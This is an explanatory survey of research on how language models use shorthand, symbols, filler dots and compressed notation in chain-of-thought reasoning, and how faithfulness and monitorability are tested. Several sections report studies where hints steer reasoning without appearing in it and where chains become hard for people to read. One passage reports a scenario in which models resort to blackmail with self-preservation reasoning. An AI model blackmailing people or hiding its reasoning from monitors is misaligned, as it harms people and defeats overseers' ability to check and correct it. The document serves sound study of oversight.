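# Shorthand and unusual tokens in the reasoning of language models

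## What intermediate steps do for a model, and what would count as an improvement

A large language model is a program that continues a text. It reads text as tokens, which are often whole words and often only parts of words, and writes its continuation one token at a time. Models do better on hard questions if they write some intermediate tokens before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Most chains of thought are ordinary prose, but models also reason in symbols, clipped notes, rows of dots, invented tokens, mixed languages and a kind of private jargon that appears during training. Researchers have reported that some of these forms work as well as prose or better. We need to know what the intermediate steps do in order to judge these reports, and to judge whether a person can still learn from the steps how the model reached its answer.

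The practice spread from a simple prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked solutions before a question for the model to imitate. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, while small models gained nothing. Developers have since moved from prompting to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result without grading the steps that led to it, so a chain of thought earns the same reward whether or not anyone can read it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained under rules that checked only its answers and output format.

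### How a written step carries a result forward

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text and transforms the result. After the last layer, the model produces probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is the same whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a long division, which limits how many operations the model can do one after another within a single token.

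Writing out intermediate results lets a model carry out more sequential steps than fit in one pass through its layers. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result computed near the top can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes input for the next pass. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as working memory and conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through it.

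*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea a mathematical form. It analyses models whose depth and numerical precision stay constant as the input length n grows. If such a model answers at once, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a constant number of layers. If it first writes T tokens, and its internal vectors widen in proportion to log n, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can compute. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate for later steps to read. Consistent with the theory, written steps greatly raised accuracy in experiments on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, tasks that theorists believe are inherently serial. The gain was largest in shallow models.

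The theorem covers what some transformer could do and leaves open what a trained one does. It also restricts only the number of tokens, so a gate's output may be a word, a digit or an arbitrary mark. Korbak and colleagues concede that, although the information has to be somewhere in the chain, a model might use the tokens with meanings that nobody else can decode. They expect readable chains from present models because training on human text leaves a strong tendency to use words as people do.

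There is some direct evidence that models compute as they write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) uses probes, small classifiers that guess a variable's value from the model's internal state. On multi-step arithmetic problems, the probes became more accurate a few tokens before the value appeared in the text.

In continuous latent reasoning, often called "neuralese", the model passes a vector of numbers from one step to the next instead of tokens, so there is no text to read. According to leaks relayed in *What is neuralese?*, OpenAI's Astra model loops through some internal layers in this way but still needs a written chain of thought to reason well.

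### One problem written three ways

Three boxes hold 12 eggs each, and five eggs break. How many eggs are whole? A current model can solve this without intermediate steps, but the problem is small enough to make it easy to see where the intermediate result goes.

| Form | Steps before the answer | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | There are three boxes with 12 eggs in each, so there are 3 × 12 = 36 eggs to begin with. Five of them break, so 36 − 5 = 31 eggs are left. | 40 |
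| Shorthand | 3×12=36; 36−5=31 | 12 |
| Dots | . . . . . . . . . . . . | 12 |

The exact counts depend on how a given model divides text into tokens. The sentences and the shorthand both write out the number 36, so the next step can use it. The dots don't record the number. They give the model twelve more positions, each processed through all the layers, and later positions can use what earlier ones computed in lower layers. But because every dot is the same, no result is fed back into the first layer. Dots can therefore add parallel computation, but they cannot lengthen the longest series of dependent operations.

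Unusual steps might help a model in three ways. They might express the same content in fewer tokens, which saves time and money. They might give the model extra positions at which to compute, regardless of which tokens fill them. Or they might be a notation that suits the problem better, as Arabic numerals suit multiplication better than Roman ones do.

One of Wei and colleagues' annotators wrote the worked solutions in a clipped style, close to the shorthand above, and these still beat direct answering by a large margin. Wei and colleagues also tested examples that contained only an equation. These helped little on GSM8K but did help on problems of one or two steps, where the equation follows easily from the question. When the examples contained only dots, as many as the equation had characters, accuracy was about the same as without any steps. The same was true when the reasoning came after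 the answer, which counts against the idea that the text helps only by activating relevant knowledge. Nobody had trained these 2022 models to use dots, and later work such as *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) has looked for hidden computation there.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports of successful shorthand tend to run together three claims.

The most modest claim of improvement is that a model reaches equal accuracy with fewer tokens. Testing it requires running the same model on the same problems, with and without the shorthand, and counting both correct answers and tokens. A fair comparison includes prose that the model has been told to keep short, since much of the saving may come from brevity rather than the notation. Halving the length while losing two points of accuracy may be a good trade, but it doesn't support a claim of equal accuracy.

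A stronger claim is that unusual steps give higher accuracy than ordinary prose. Testing it requires equal training, because if only the model with an invented vocabulary has had an extra round of training, any gain may come from that round. Puduppully and colleagues kept the training equal. They trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic set of word problems whose generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step. The models differed only in the written steps that accompanied the training problems. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, the model trained on clean steps scored 58.0%. A model trained on mildly shuffled steps (the 10% setting) scored 60.1%, although none of the chains it wrote passed the checker. At the 30% setting, the score fell to 27.8%.

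The two-point difference rests on a single run of the clean model, so it is no reason to think that scrambling helps. The experiment does show that steps can be useful in training even when they are invalid as a derivation. But this usefulness is limited. Models trained on steps from entirely different problems answered 82% of familiar-length problems correctly, but the short problems raised that average a great deal. On longer problems, the models did little better than a program that always answers zero.

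The remaining claim is that the unusual tokens are necessary for the answer. Showing this requires removing the odd tokens, keeping the number of positions the same, and finding that the model fails. High accuracy is not enough, nor is evidence that the chain as a whole is necessary. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the whole of a successful chain, including any odd words in it, so a model can acquire the habit of using them as an accidental by-product even if they contributed nothing to its success.

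### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Readability also divides into three properties. Legibility is how well a person or another model can follow the written steps. Faithfulness is how far the steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability, the most practical of the three, is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from the steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability declined from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways it can fail: the steps lack the relevant information, the information is there but hard to understand, or the observer reads it and still predicts wrongly.

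In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) add the notion of coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. They score it separately from legibility, so a chain in a foreign language can have perfect coverage and no legibility. Neither score measures faithfulness. They note that measuring faithfulness would require interpreting the model's internal computation, which nobody can yet do completely.

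A chain can be legible and still unfaithful. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models hard thyroid cases to diagnose and compared how often they got the diagnosis right with and without a given fact about the patient. If p₁ is the rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, then (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. If the rates are 50% and 40%, for instance, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The bound for the patient's sex was 19%, yet the patient's sex almost never appeared in the chains. This figure covers only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without a chain, so the model almost always needed the chain to get them right.

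A fact can steer a model's reasoning without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied chains in which a model adopted a wrong answer that a "professor" had suggested in the prompt, but never mentioned the suggestion. They moved the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model ended at the professor's answer, and the rise was usually gradual. No single sentence revealed the hint's influence, which was spread across many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to double back.

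A model can also use a chain that people find hard or impossible to read. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled all the words of finished chains for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so that no person could follow them. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, still gave the right answer 77.67% of the time with the scrambled chains, and never without a chain. The model may have copied some of these answers, since a finished chain usually contains its own answer. Bhambri (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained models on four kinds of reasoning text and had 100 people rate the texts for interpretability. Training on the raw chains of DeepSeek's R1 model produced the best accuracy, but those chains got the worst ratings.

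### Tests on the written steps, and their weakness

Nobody can compare a chain with the model's real reasoning, so researchers alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) established the approach that later studies followed in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

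The truncation test cut each chain after every sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. If the answer no longer changes after the second sentence, the model wrote the remaining sentences after its answer was settled. *LIFT* (2025) uses a version of this test to score step i: log p(answer | question, whole chain) − log p(answer | question, steps before i). Suppose the model gives the answer "31 eggs" a probability of 0.95 with the whole chain. If the probability is still 0.90 after a cut, the score is about 0.05, and the missing steps hardly mattered. If it drops to 0.10, the score is about 2.25.

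Lanham and colleagues found that the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How often the chain changed the answer did not predict how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order in a related test, where another model put a mistake in one sentence of the chain and the original model continued from there.

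In the paraphrase test, a language model reworded the beginning of each chain of thought without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. Replacing the whole chain with dots was no more accurate than answering directly.

A later paper, *CRoS* (2026), shuffles the lines of a chain and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, by contrast, found that line order carried almost none of the information that models needed to extract an answer. Those models were reading finished chains, and a model that has to write one may well need the order, as the fall at Puduppully and colleagues' 30% setting suggests.

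A model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so deleting it once may not show whether it mattered. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. In a scenario where models resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after a few rounds and their absence changed little, while sentences that laid out a plan kept reappearing and mattered more.

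All these tests share a weakness. They use edited chains that the model would not have written, and models handle unfamiliar text less well. If accuracy falls after an edit, the deleted words may have carried meaning, or the gap itself may have disrupted the model. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that long strings of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks, possibly because nothing similar occurs in training. Unfamiliar text can also make an edit's effect look too small. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into chains that were leading to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other chains had almost no effect, because the model often ignored or overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the blackmail completely.

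The position of the answer can also be misleading. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the final third of GSM8K chains, and a small model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When the closing line that states the answer was removed first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Most of the apparent importance of the late steps came from the model copying that line. The effect was strong in models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and nearly gone at 32 billion.

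One remedy for unfamiliarity is to train the model on the edited chains before testing it. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, lost no performance when it learned to work with paraphrased reasoning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) instead trained a model on examples with 67% of the steps deleted. The model then used typical reasoning words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy did not improve to match. If a model does well after it has learned to use paraphrases, the original wording was not necessary, but the experiment cannot show whether the model used that wording before the retraining.

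## Asking a model to write symbols or short notes

The easiest way to change how a model writes its reasoning steps is to ask it to in the prompt. This requires no retraining, so the same model can write both shorthand and prose, and differences between the two cannot come from unequal training. But the prompts can differ in more than notation, because most contain worked examples. The number, content and correctness of those examples can affect accuracy as much as the choice between words and symbols.

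### Slashes instead of sentences

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model plans better when symbols replace phrases such as "on top of" (*Chain-of-Symbol Prompting for Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*). In their main task, Brick World, the model reads a description of a pile of bricks, given one relation at a time, and must work out which bricks to remove, and in what order, to reach a particular one. To prepare the worked examples, they had a model solve sample problems in prose and corrected its mistakes. They then replaced each spatial relation with an arbitrary symbol and kept only the symbols and the object names.

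In one example, brick B stands in front of A, and C in front of B. D sits on C, E on D, and F on E. The question is how to get C.

| Notation | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prose (slightly condensed) | C is in front of B. D is on top of C. E is on top of D. F is on top of E. Remove F, then E, then D. C is now free. | F, E, D, C |
| Symbols | C->B->A, C//D//E//F | F, E, D, C |

A program generated 5,500 test problems: 4,000 in Brick World, 1,000 about moving objects between boxes, and 500 about finding the nearest shop, school or other landmark on a map. Some Brick World problems had a single stack, while others also had bricks in front of one another. In the easiest version, the labels ran alphabetically up the stack and the sentences described the bricks in order from the bottom up. Harder versions shuffled the labels, the sentences or both. Hu and colleagues also used SPARTUN, an existing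 set of questions about spatial relations. Most of the results come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2023.

| Task (accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, %) | Prose, no examples | Prose, five examples | Symbols, five examples | Tokens in the example steps, prose → symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stack, in order | 61.0 | 81.0 | 96.6 | 407 → 139 |
| Single stack, labels shuffled | 31.8 | 75.1 | 92.6 | 407 → 139 |
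| Single stack, both shuffled | 28.2 | 43.0 | 69.7 | 407 → 139 |
| Stacks and rows, in order | 32.7 | 25.0 | 60.7 | 546 → 341 |
| Stacks and rows, labels shuffled | 13.0 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 546 → 341 |
| Nearest landmark | 52.8 | 53.6 | 74.9 | 390 → 239 |
| Moving objects | 18.6 | 64.1 | 68.4 | 653 → 534 |
| SPARTUN | – | 47.1 | 49.4 | 198 → 167 |

The headline result is a gain of 60.8 percentage points, from 31.8% to 92.6%, on single stacks with shuffled labels. However, the symbol prompts included five worked examples and the prose prompts had none. Prose with five examples reached 75.1%, which leaves 17.5 points attributable to the notation. The gap was wider on stacks and rows in order, at 35.7 points, but there the prose examples lowered the model's score. The prose score also depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points across three sets.

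The token counts cover the worked steps in the prompt, so the reported cut of 65.8%, from 407 to 139 tokens, reduces what the model reads rather than what it writes. On the task of moving objects, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, but precision, the share of objects in the model's answer that belonged there, fell from 81.7% to 71.2%.

Hu and colleagues also tried other marks in place of the slashes on the hardest single-stack problems. Accuracy stayed about the same, with the comma slightly ahead. When they left out the marks, accuracy fell sharply even though the steps were shorter, so brevity alone cannot account for the gain. The gain seems to depend on having something that keeps the items apart and in order, and almost any mark will do. In four of the five examples in the printed single-stack prompt, the bricks are listed from top to bottom, but in the fifth they are listed from bottom to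 top. A person reading such a chain would have to go back to the problem to find out which brick is on top.

Some of the advantage of symbols over prose may come from better worked examples. One of the five prose examples printed for single stacks has a wrong answer. The requested brick is already on top, but the solution first removes the two bricks beneath it. The symbolic examples for this task use different problems, and all their answers are correct. On the landmark task, the first prose example gives one store as nearer without adding up the distance to the other, while the symbolic version includes both totals, 600 and 700 metres. The symbolic examples also contain mistakes, including a route with two stops that don't belong on it.

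Whether symbols helped also depended on how capable the model was. With the open Llama 2 models, symbols often failed to beat prose at 7 and 13 billion parameters but beat it on all three planning tasks at 70 billion. GPT-4's score on SPARTUN rose from 69.8% to 72.6% with symbols. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Five words a step

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) took a broader approach in *Chain of Draft*, prompting the model to think step by step but keep only a minimal draft of each step, five words at most. The word limit is an unenforced guideline, and there is no limit on the number of steps. Xu and colleagues, who work at Zoom, wanted to reduce cost and waiting time.

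In the paper's example, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny, and now has 12. How many did he give away? The prose solution takes six numbered steps to restate the situation, explain that subtraction will find the difference, set up the subtraction in words, and carry it out. The draft solution is "20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8."

Xu and colleagues reused the worked examples from Wei and colleagues for prose and wrote short steps by hand for the drafts. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, questions about dates and sports, and a puzzle in which the model has to say which side of a coin is up after people flip it or leave it alone.

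| Task and model | Direct answer, accuracy | Prose, accuracy (tokens) | Drafts, accuracy (tokens) | Draft tokens as share of prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 95.4% (205.1) | 91.1% (43.9) | 21.4% |
| GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 95.8% (190.0) | 91.4% (39.8) | 20.9% |
| Dates, GPT-4o | 72.6% | 90.2% (75.7) | 88.1% (30.2) | 39.9% |
| Dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 87.0% (172.5) | 89.7% (31.3) | 18.1% |
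| Sports, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 95.9% (28.7) | 98.3% (15.0) | 52.3% |
| Sports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.6% | 93.2% (189.4) | 97.3% (14.3) | 7.6% |
| Coin flips, GPT-4o | 73.2% | 100% (52.4) | 100% (16.8) | 32.1% |
| Coin flips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 100% (135.3) | 100% (18.9) | 14.0% |

The much-quoted claim that Chain of Draft uses "only 7.6% of the tokens" comes from one of these results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the sports questions. The figure is that low mainly because Claude's prose reasoning was long, at 189.4 tokens compared with 14.3 for its drafts. GPT-4o's drafts on the same questions were about as long, at 15.0 tokens, but its prose took only 28.7, so its drafts used 52.3% as many tokens as its prose. The sports questions also needed written steps least, since both models got at least 90% right without any.

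On arithmetic, the drafts used about a fifth as many tokens as prose, but both models' accuracy fell by a little over four points, which roughly doubled the number of wrong answers. GPT-4o's average response time fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.0. Drafts matched or beat prose on the coin flips and sports questions, and on dates with Claude.

Xu and colleagues also reported that the method performed poorly without worked examples. In that setting, GPT-4o scored 84.4% on GSM8K with drafts and 94.8% with prose, while Claude scored 65.5% with drafts and 90.4% with prose. Claude scored 61.9% when it answered directly, so 74 tokens of notes per question raised its score by only 3.6 points.

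Small models scored lower with drafts than with prose, even when given examples. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, scored 24.2% with drafts and 32.5% with prose, and the 3-billion version scored 43.1% and 59.1%. Llama 3.2 3B scored 52.5% and 70.7%, and Zoom's own 2.3-billion-parameter model scored 50.9% and 77.7%. Xu and colleagues suspect that such drafts are rare in training data, and expect that fine-tuning on them would help. Every small model still scored far higher with drafts than with direct answers, which all scored below 8%.

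### What happened when others tried it

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought*, ran the five-word prompt without examples and found similar losses. On GSM8K, GPT-4o fell from 96.0% to 85.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 91.0% to 67.7%. They also tested two models trained to reason at length. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, fell from 94% to 52% on GSM8K but rose from 87% to 93% on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini kept its accuracy on GSM8K but wrote 806 tokens instead of 422, and its output also grew on the other three benchmarks. As Gong and colleagues point out, the limit applies to each step, so a model can make up for short steps by writing more of them.

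Token savings were smaller in software engineering. In *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering*, Yang (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Typical notes were "Find validation method" and "Need intersection check". The average response shrank from 1,188 tokens to 658, or 55.4% of the original. Four more elaborate templates, which sorted the notes under headings or added a round of revision, used between 61.0% and 76.4% of the original tokens.

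Yang contrasts the 55.4% with the earlier 7.6%, which he takes to be a result for mathematics, and attributes the difference to the complexity of software. The comparable figure for mathematics is about 21%. Part of the remaining gap arises because his totals include the code itself, which no limit on reasoning steps can shorten. Responses with no reasoning averaged 277 tokens. If the code was equally long in every condition, subtracting 277 tokens from each total leaves about 381 tokens of notes and 911 of prose, which makes the notes 42% as long as the prose.

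It is unclear whether the shorter reasoning produced equally good code. A language model graded about 50 of the patches on a ten-point scale. Patches written after prose averaged 8.7, those written after notes averaged 8.2, and those written with no reasoning averaged 6.5. Yang did not measure how many patches passed the projects' tests and acknowledges that future work needs more rigorous testing.

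### A notation for each kind of question

*Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) kept the steps short but varied their form. A small classifier reads each question and picks one of three notations. For questions that require linking facts, the model writes a chain of concepts. Asked for the currency used in Seoul, it writes "#Seoul → #South Korea → Won". For arithmetic, it lists the variables and writes equations. For technical subjects, it uses the field's abbreviations. A note on whether a heart-attack treatment contains aspirin ends with "Aspirin ∈ MONA", where MONA is a doctors' acronym for four treatments.

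They compared this with full prose, Chain of Draft and prose capped at 45 words, using seven models and 15 sets of questions. The averages over the seven models were as follows.

| Method | All questions | Mathematics | Linking several facts | Medicine | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prose | 79.1% | 80.0% | 77.9% | 67.7% | 228 |
| Chain of Draft | 74.4% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 61.1% | 55 |
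| Prose, 45 words at most | 74.4% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 59.7% | 72 |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 78.0% | 78.0% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 60 |

Sketch-of-Thought saved about 73% of the tokens and lost 1.1 points of accuracy. In mathematics, only two of the seven models improved and average accuracy fell by two points, although Aytes and colleagues say the method improves accuracy there. The two Llama models lost six to eight points in mathematics. All seven models improved on questions that require linking several facts.

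Chain of Draft did much worse here than in its original tests. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell from 94.9% to 67.8%. On the medical questions, GPT-4o fell from 75.2% to 46.3%. The prompts may explain some of this. Every prompt contained three examples. Sketch-of-Thought's examples all used the notation that suited the question, while the other methods' examples came from three different fields, so a model given an arithmetic problem saw only one arithmetic example. Sketch-of-Thought also used more tokens on mathematics than Chain of Draft, 78 against 66. Its nine-point advantage in mathematics could come from the notation, the better-matched examples or the extra length.

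### Text that people can hardly read

A model can also read text far denser than five-word notes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents for another model, with no regard for human readers. The prompt encouraged the compressing model to use the densest words from any language, as well as emoji and logical symbols. In the compressed version of a Chinese court judgment, "π&Δ1 sign K for 🏠" means that a buyer and a developer signed a contract for a flat.

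The experiment compresses the text a model reads before answering a question, but not the model's own reasoning, so it doesn't directly test reasoning in such a notation. The results do show that compression can make a text hard for people without making it equally hard for a model. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed passages than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate. Zhu and colleagues' most favourable summary figure is 99.5% "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. Fidelity here means accuracy on questions about the text, relative to accuracy with the full text, and is unrelated to faithfulness.

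Strong compression often made the reasoning longer. On questions about long passages, a DeepSeek model wrote an average of 473 tokens of reasoning when it read the original text, 628 when it read a version compressed by Claude, and 2,493 when it read one compressed by Kimi. Its accuracy fell from 94.4% on the original to 90.2% on Claude's version and 69.6% on Kimi's. The effect varied between pairs of models. On another benchmark, Gemini's reasoning shrank from 6,268 tokens to 3,727 when it read text compressed by Qwen.

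The unusual notation probably didn't cause the longer reasoning, because reasoning also got longer when the text was heavily compressed into ordinary summaries and when a program shortened it by dropping tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when details are missing or hard to find, the model uses more tokens trying to reconstruct them. Counting only the reduction in input tokens therefore overstates the total reduction.

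### Symbols, brevity or examples

Chain of Draft gives the clearest evidence that examples matter. When Xu and colleagues removed the examples, Claude's GSM8K score fell by about 26 points with drafts and about 5 with prose, while GPT-4o's fell by about 7 points with drafts and less than 1 with prose. Models have seen a lot of worked-out prose in training and need little help to produce it. For terse notes, examples show them which facts to keep, and the instruction alone does this poorly.

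Neither Hu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues controlled for brevity by testing prose under a similar length limit. In studies that did, Chain of Draft showed little advantage. When Gong and colleagues tested models without examples, GPT-4o scored 94.1% on GSM8K with a 45-word limit, using 91 tokens. This was eight points better than with five-word notes, which used 78 tokens. Claude scored 22 points higher with the 45-word limit than with the notes, though it used almost twice as many tokens. *SketchThinker-R1* (2026) includes both methods among its baselines for a model that reads images and text. Their accuracies were within about one point of each other on all four benchmarks, and both averaged between 63 and 77 tokens. These results suggest that Chain of Draft's savings come mostly from writing less, which a model can also do in ordinary sentences.

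Sketch-of-Thought is better evidence for notation, since it beat capped prose by 3.6 points on average with fewer tokens. But capped prose did slightly better on both Llama models, and a few large drops pulled down capped prose's average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 84.0% to 48.4% on one set of commonsense questions. A drop that large on easy questions looks more like trouble with the instruction than an inability to reason in short prose.

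Gong and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the model to use symbols and abbreviations, drop articles, avoid needless words and solve the problem internally. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored 93.4% on GSM8K using 57 tokens, which was fewer tokens and higher accuracy than with five-word notes. But Claude's accuracy on MathQA fell from 90.0% to 69.9%. Because the prompt always combined symbols with the other instructions, these results can't isolate the effect of symbols.

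The study of compressed input comes closest to a comparison at equal length. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini either readable summaries or the dense notation on a test of memory for long conversations. The summaries used 1,366 tokens per question and gave 61.1% accuracy, while the notation used 1,382 and gave 62.5%. The full conversations were twice as long and gave 64.8%. The notation may therefore have preserved slightly more information per token, but the difference is small, and the model was reading the notation rather than reasoning in it.

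A decisive test of written steps would use the same problems and intermediate results in every worked example and change only how the prompt expresses them. For Brick World, the missing condition is terse prose such as "F on E, E on D, D on C". If this worked as well as the slashes, the benefit would come from reducing the problem to an ordered list. Better results with slashes at equal length would mean that the notation itself helps. Running the test with and without worked examples would show how much of either effect the model had to learn from the prompt.

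The comparison should also include direct answers. Aytes and colleagues left them out, so their results don't show how many of the questions the models would have answered correctly without writing any steps.

### Whether the notes explain the answer

Neither these prompting studies nor the study of compressed input tested faithfulness. The usual test, which alters the steps and checks whether the answer changes, would be easy to apply to short notes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) applies it to the end of a written draft. An experimenter could change C//D//E//F to C//E//D//F and see whether the model removes the bricks in the wrong order, or change the 8 in the lollipop problem to a 9.

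The accuracy figures give only indirect evidence of how the models used their notes. GPT-4o answered 53.3% of the GSM8K problems correctly with no steps and 91.1% with drafts, so writing something helped on a large share of them. For Claude without worked examples, the drafts made so little difference that most of its correct answers probably did not need them. Neither comparison shows which parts of a note the model used, or whether it relied on something it left out.

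The researchers haven't tested their claims about readability either. Aytes and colleagues call their sketches interpretable but warn that compressed steps may be unsuitable in medicine and law, where people may need to see the full reasoning. Hu and colleagues argue that symbolic steps are easier than prose for people to check and correct, but they don't report testing this with people.

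## Intermediate steps that carry no readable meaning

Even the shortest notes in the prompting studies recorded something about the problem, so their content may have helped the model. Other experiments rule this out, either by putting the same filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before every answer or by training a model to write a well-formed derivation that belongs to a different problem. A reader cannot learn from either kind of text how the model found its answer, yet the model is sometimes far more accurate than when it answers directly.

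### Teaching small models to use blank tokens

In the first experiments, Lanham and colleagues' dots did not help, and Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found the same with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. One possible reason is that training had not prepared these models to use blank positions.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (*Think before you speak*, 2023) tested this by adding a "pause token" to the vocabulary. They trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, inserting pause tokens at random points, equal to a tenth of the text's length. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on each of nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pause tokens between each question and its answer.

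The larger model beat an ordinary model of the same size on eight of the nine tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, and 8 points on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K it gained only one point, from 7.5% to 8.5%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with pauses trained on 10% less real text. Pausing during the initial training but not afterwards clearly helped on only two tasks, which suggests most of the gain came from the extra positions before the answer. When Goyal and colleagues introduced the pauses only in fine-tuning, gains were smaller and rarer, and the GSM8K score fell.

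Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a problem where plain dots should help. In their 3SUM task, the model reads a list of short digit strings and decides whether any three add up to zero in every digit when carries are dropped. For example, given A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in both columns, which leaves 0 without the carry.

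A list of four items has six pairs, so a model can use six dots to compute one pair's sum each. The sum at the dot for B and C is 97. In the next layer, the model checks at each dot whether a third item cancels the sum, and at this dot D does. At the answer position, the model then checks whether there was a match at any dot. The model can process all the dots at the same time because none depends on another's result.

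Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. With lists of six items, it learned the task with or without dots. With lists of twelve, it scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them, even though the version without dots made five times as many passes through the training data. To check that the model used the dots for relevant computation, the researchers retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number.

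In a second task, 2SUM, the model counts the pairs of entries in a list that cancel. Every digit in the list has been shifted by an amount revealed only at the end, so the model can't count the pairs as it reads. The best of five runs scored 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. The filler in this task was the shifted list repeated with dots in between, so it had some content.

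To use the dots, the models also had to be trained on written steps. Half of the 3SUM training examples had dots, and the other half had written steps that added up the pairs in a fixed order. Training on dots alone left accuracy on lists of fourteen at about 71%, no better than answering directly. When Pfau and colleagues instead used written steps in which each calculation depended on the result of an earlier one, as human reasoning often does, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary text contains plenty of this dependent reasoning, so it was unclear whether large models would ever learn to use filler from it.

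### Parallel and sequential computation

Dots suit 3SUM because the work splits into independent parts, unlike the egg problem, where the subtraction has to wait for the total.

Goyal and colleagues compare pause tokens with a chain of thought by counting operations. A model with L layers can carry out about L operations in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes M tokens and reads each one back, it can carry out up to about M × L operations in sequence. M pause tokens leave the limit at about L and only add operations that run in parallel within each layer. In a model with 60 layers, 100 written tokens allow about 6,000 operations in sequence, compared with about 60 for 100 pause tokens.

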